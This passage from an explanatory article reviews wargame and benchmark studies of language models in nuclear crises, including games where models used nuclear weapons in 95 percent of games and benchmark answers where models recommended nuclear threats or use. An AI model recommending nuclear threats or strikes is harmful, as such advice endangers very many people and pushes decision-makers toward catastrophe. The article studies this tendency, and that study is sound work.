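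The rules, however, rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that had chosen the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. Deaths did not affect who won. The prompts also encouraged escalation, since one leader was described as having a high tolerance for risk and some players were told that their opportunity might not come again. A human playing to win under these rules might also have used nuclear weapons often, but Payne had no human players for comparison.

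Payne answers that the models behaved very differently even though they received the same profiles and played both sides. That is a good reason to think they differ from one another, but it doesn't show that the models caused the high level of nuclear use, since the rules they all shared could have caused it.

### Advice about nuclear crises

Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The models are more likely to draft options for people. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested that role by asking eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to recommend actions to real countries in invented situations. The researchers, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

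In the questions about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended actual use less than 2 percent of the time, and Claude never did.

The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked only once couldn't know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Gemini gave the most consistent answers but also recommended nuclear use most often.

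The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the wording did. On average, the models recommended nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some deliberately threaten early use.

Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what governments do in a crisis, such as consulting allies or asking for more information. In a small check, the researchers added "none of the above" to the escalation questions, and the models chose it 19 percent of the time. When they did, they mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. A military system would also have its own instructions and documents, so it could behave quite differently from the models tested.

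### Where the results agree and clash

The studies of language models appear to disagree wildly about nuclear use, partly because they count different things.

| Study | What the models did | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Ran eight countries for 14 turns | 0 to 0.21% of actions; about 7% without feedback training |
| Elbaum and Panter | Ran the same game with one small model | About 0.25% of actions by default; none with the calming prompt |
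| Payne | Ran two nuclear powers for up to 40 turns | 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommended one of five actions, once | Under 2% of answers |

Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave the two sides 32 choices between them. If each choice had a 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be

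1 − 0.98<sup>32</sup> ≈ 48 percent

Counting by game can therefore raise a rate of 2 percent to almost 50 percent, but not to 95 percent. The rest of the difference probably comes from the rules, the storylines and an opponent that retaliates. Differences between the models tested may also have contributed, although both studies included GPT-5.2.

The two studies also differ on the effect of pressure. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, GPT-5.2 became only 4 percentage points more likely to recommend a nuclear option. Payne's deadlines seem to have changed the same model's behavior far more. Restraint means certain defeat on the last turn of a losing game, but a model that is only told of danger can still recommend it.

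The studies agree that no single run or prompt reliably shows what a model will do. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that researchers need to calibrate AI players and repeat games under controlled conditions to get beyond anecdote. Because repeating a game costs far more with human experts than with software, the only direct comparison with experts here uses models from 2024 or earlier. Companies have since replaced even the models in the 2026 studies with stronger ones.

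The experiments also didn't test whether people would follow a model's advice to make a threat. People deferred to a machine about what was in a picture, while models recommended threats that no person had to accept or reject. Multiplying the rate of deference by the rate of recommended threats would be wrong, because an officer might readily accept a label and still refuse to threaten nuclear war. Jensen and colleagues want later studies to collect expert answers and test whether a model's tendencies change what people decide. Such a study could give officers the same crisis with and without a model's advice, and vary both the quality of the advice and the time they have to question it.
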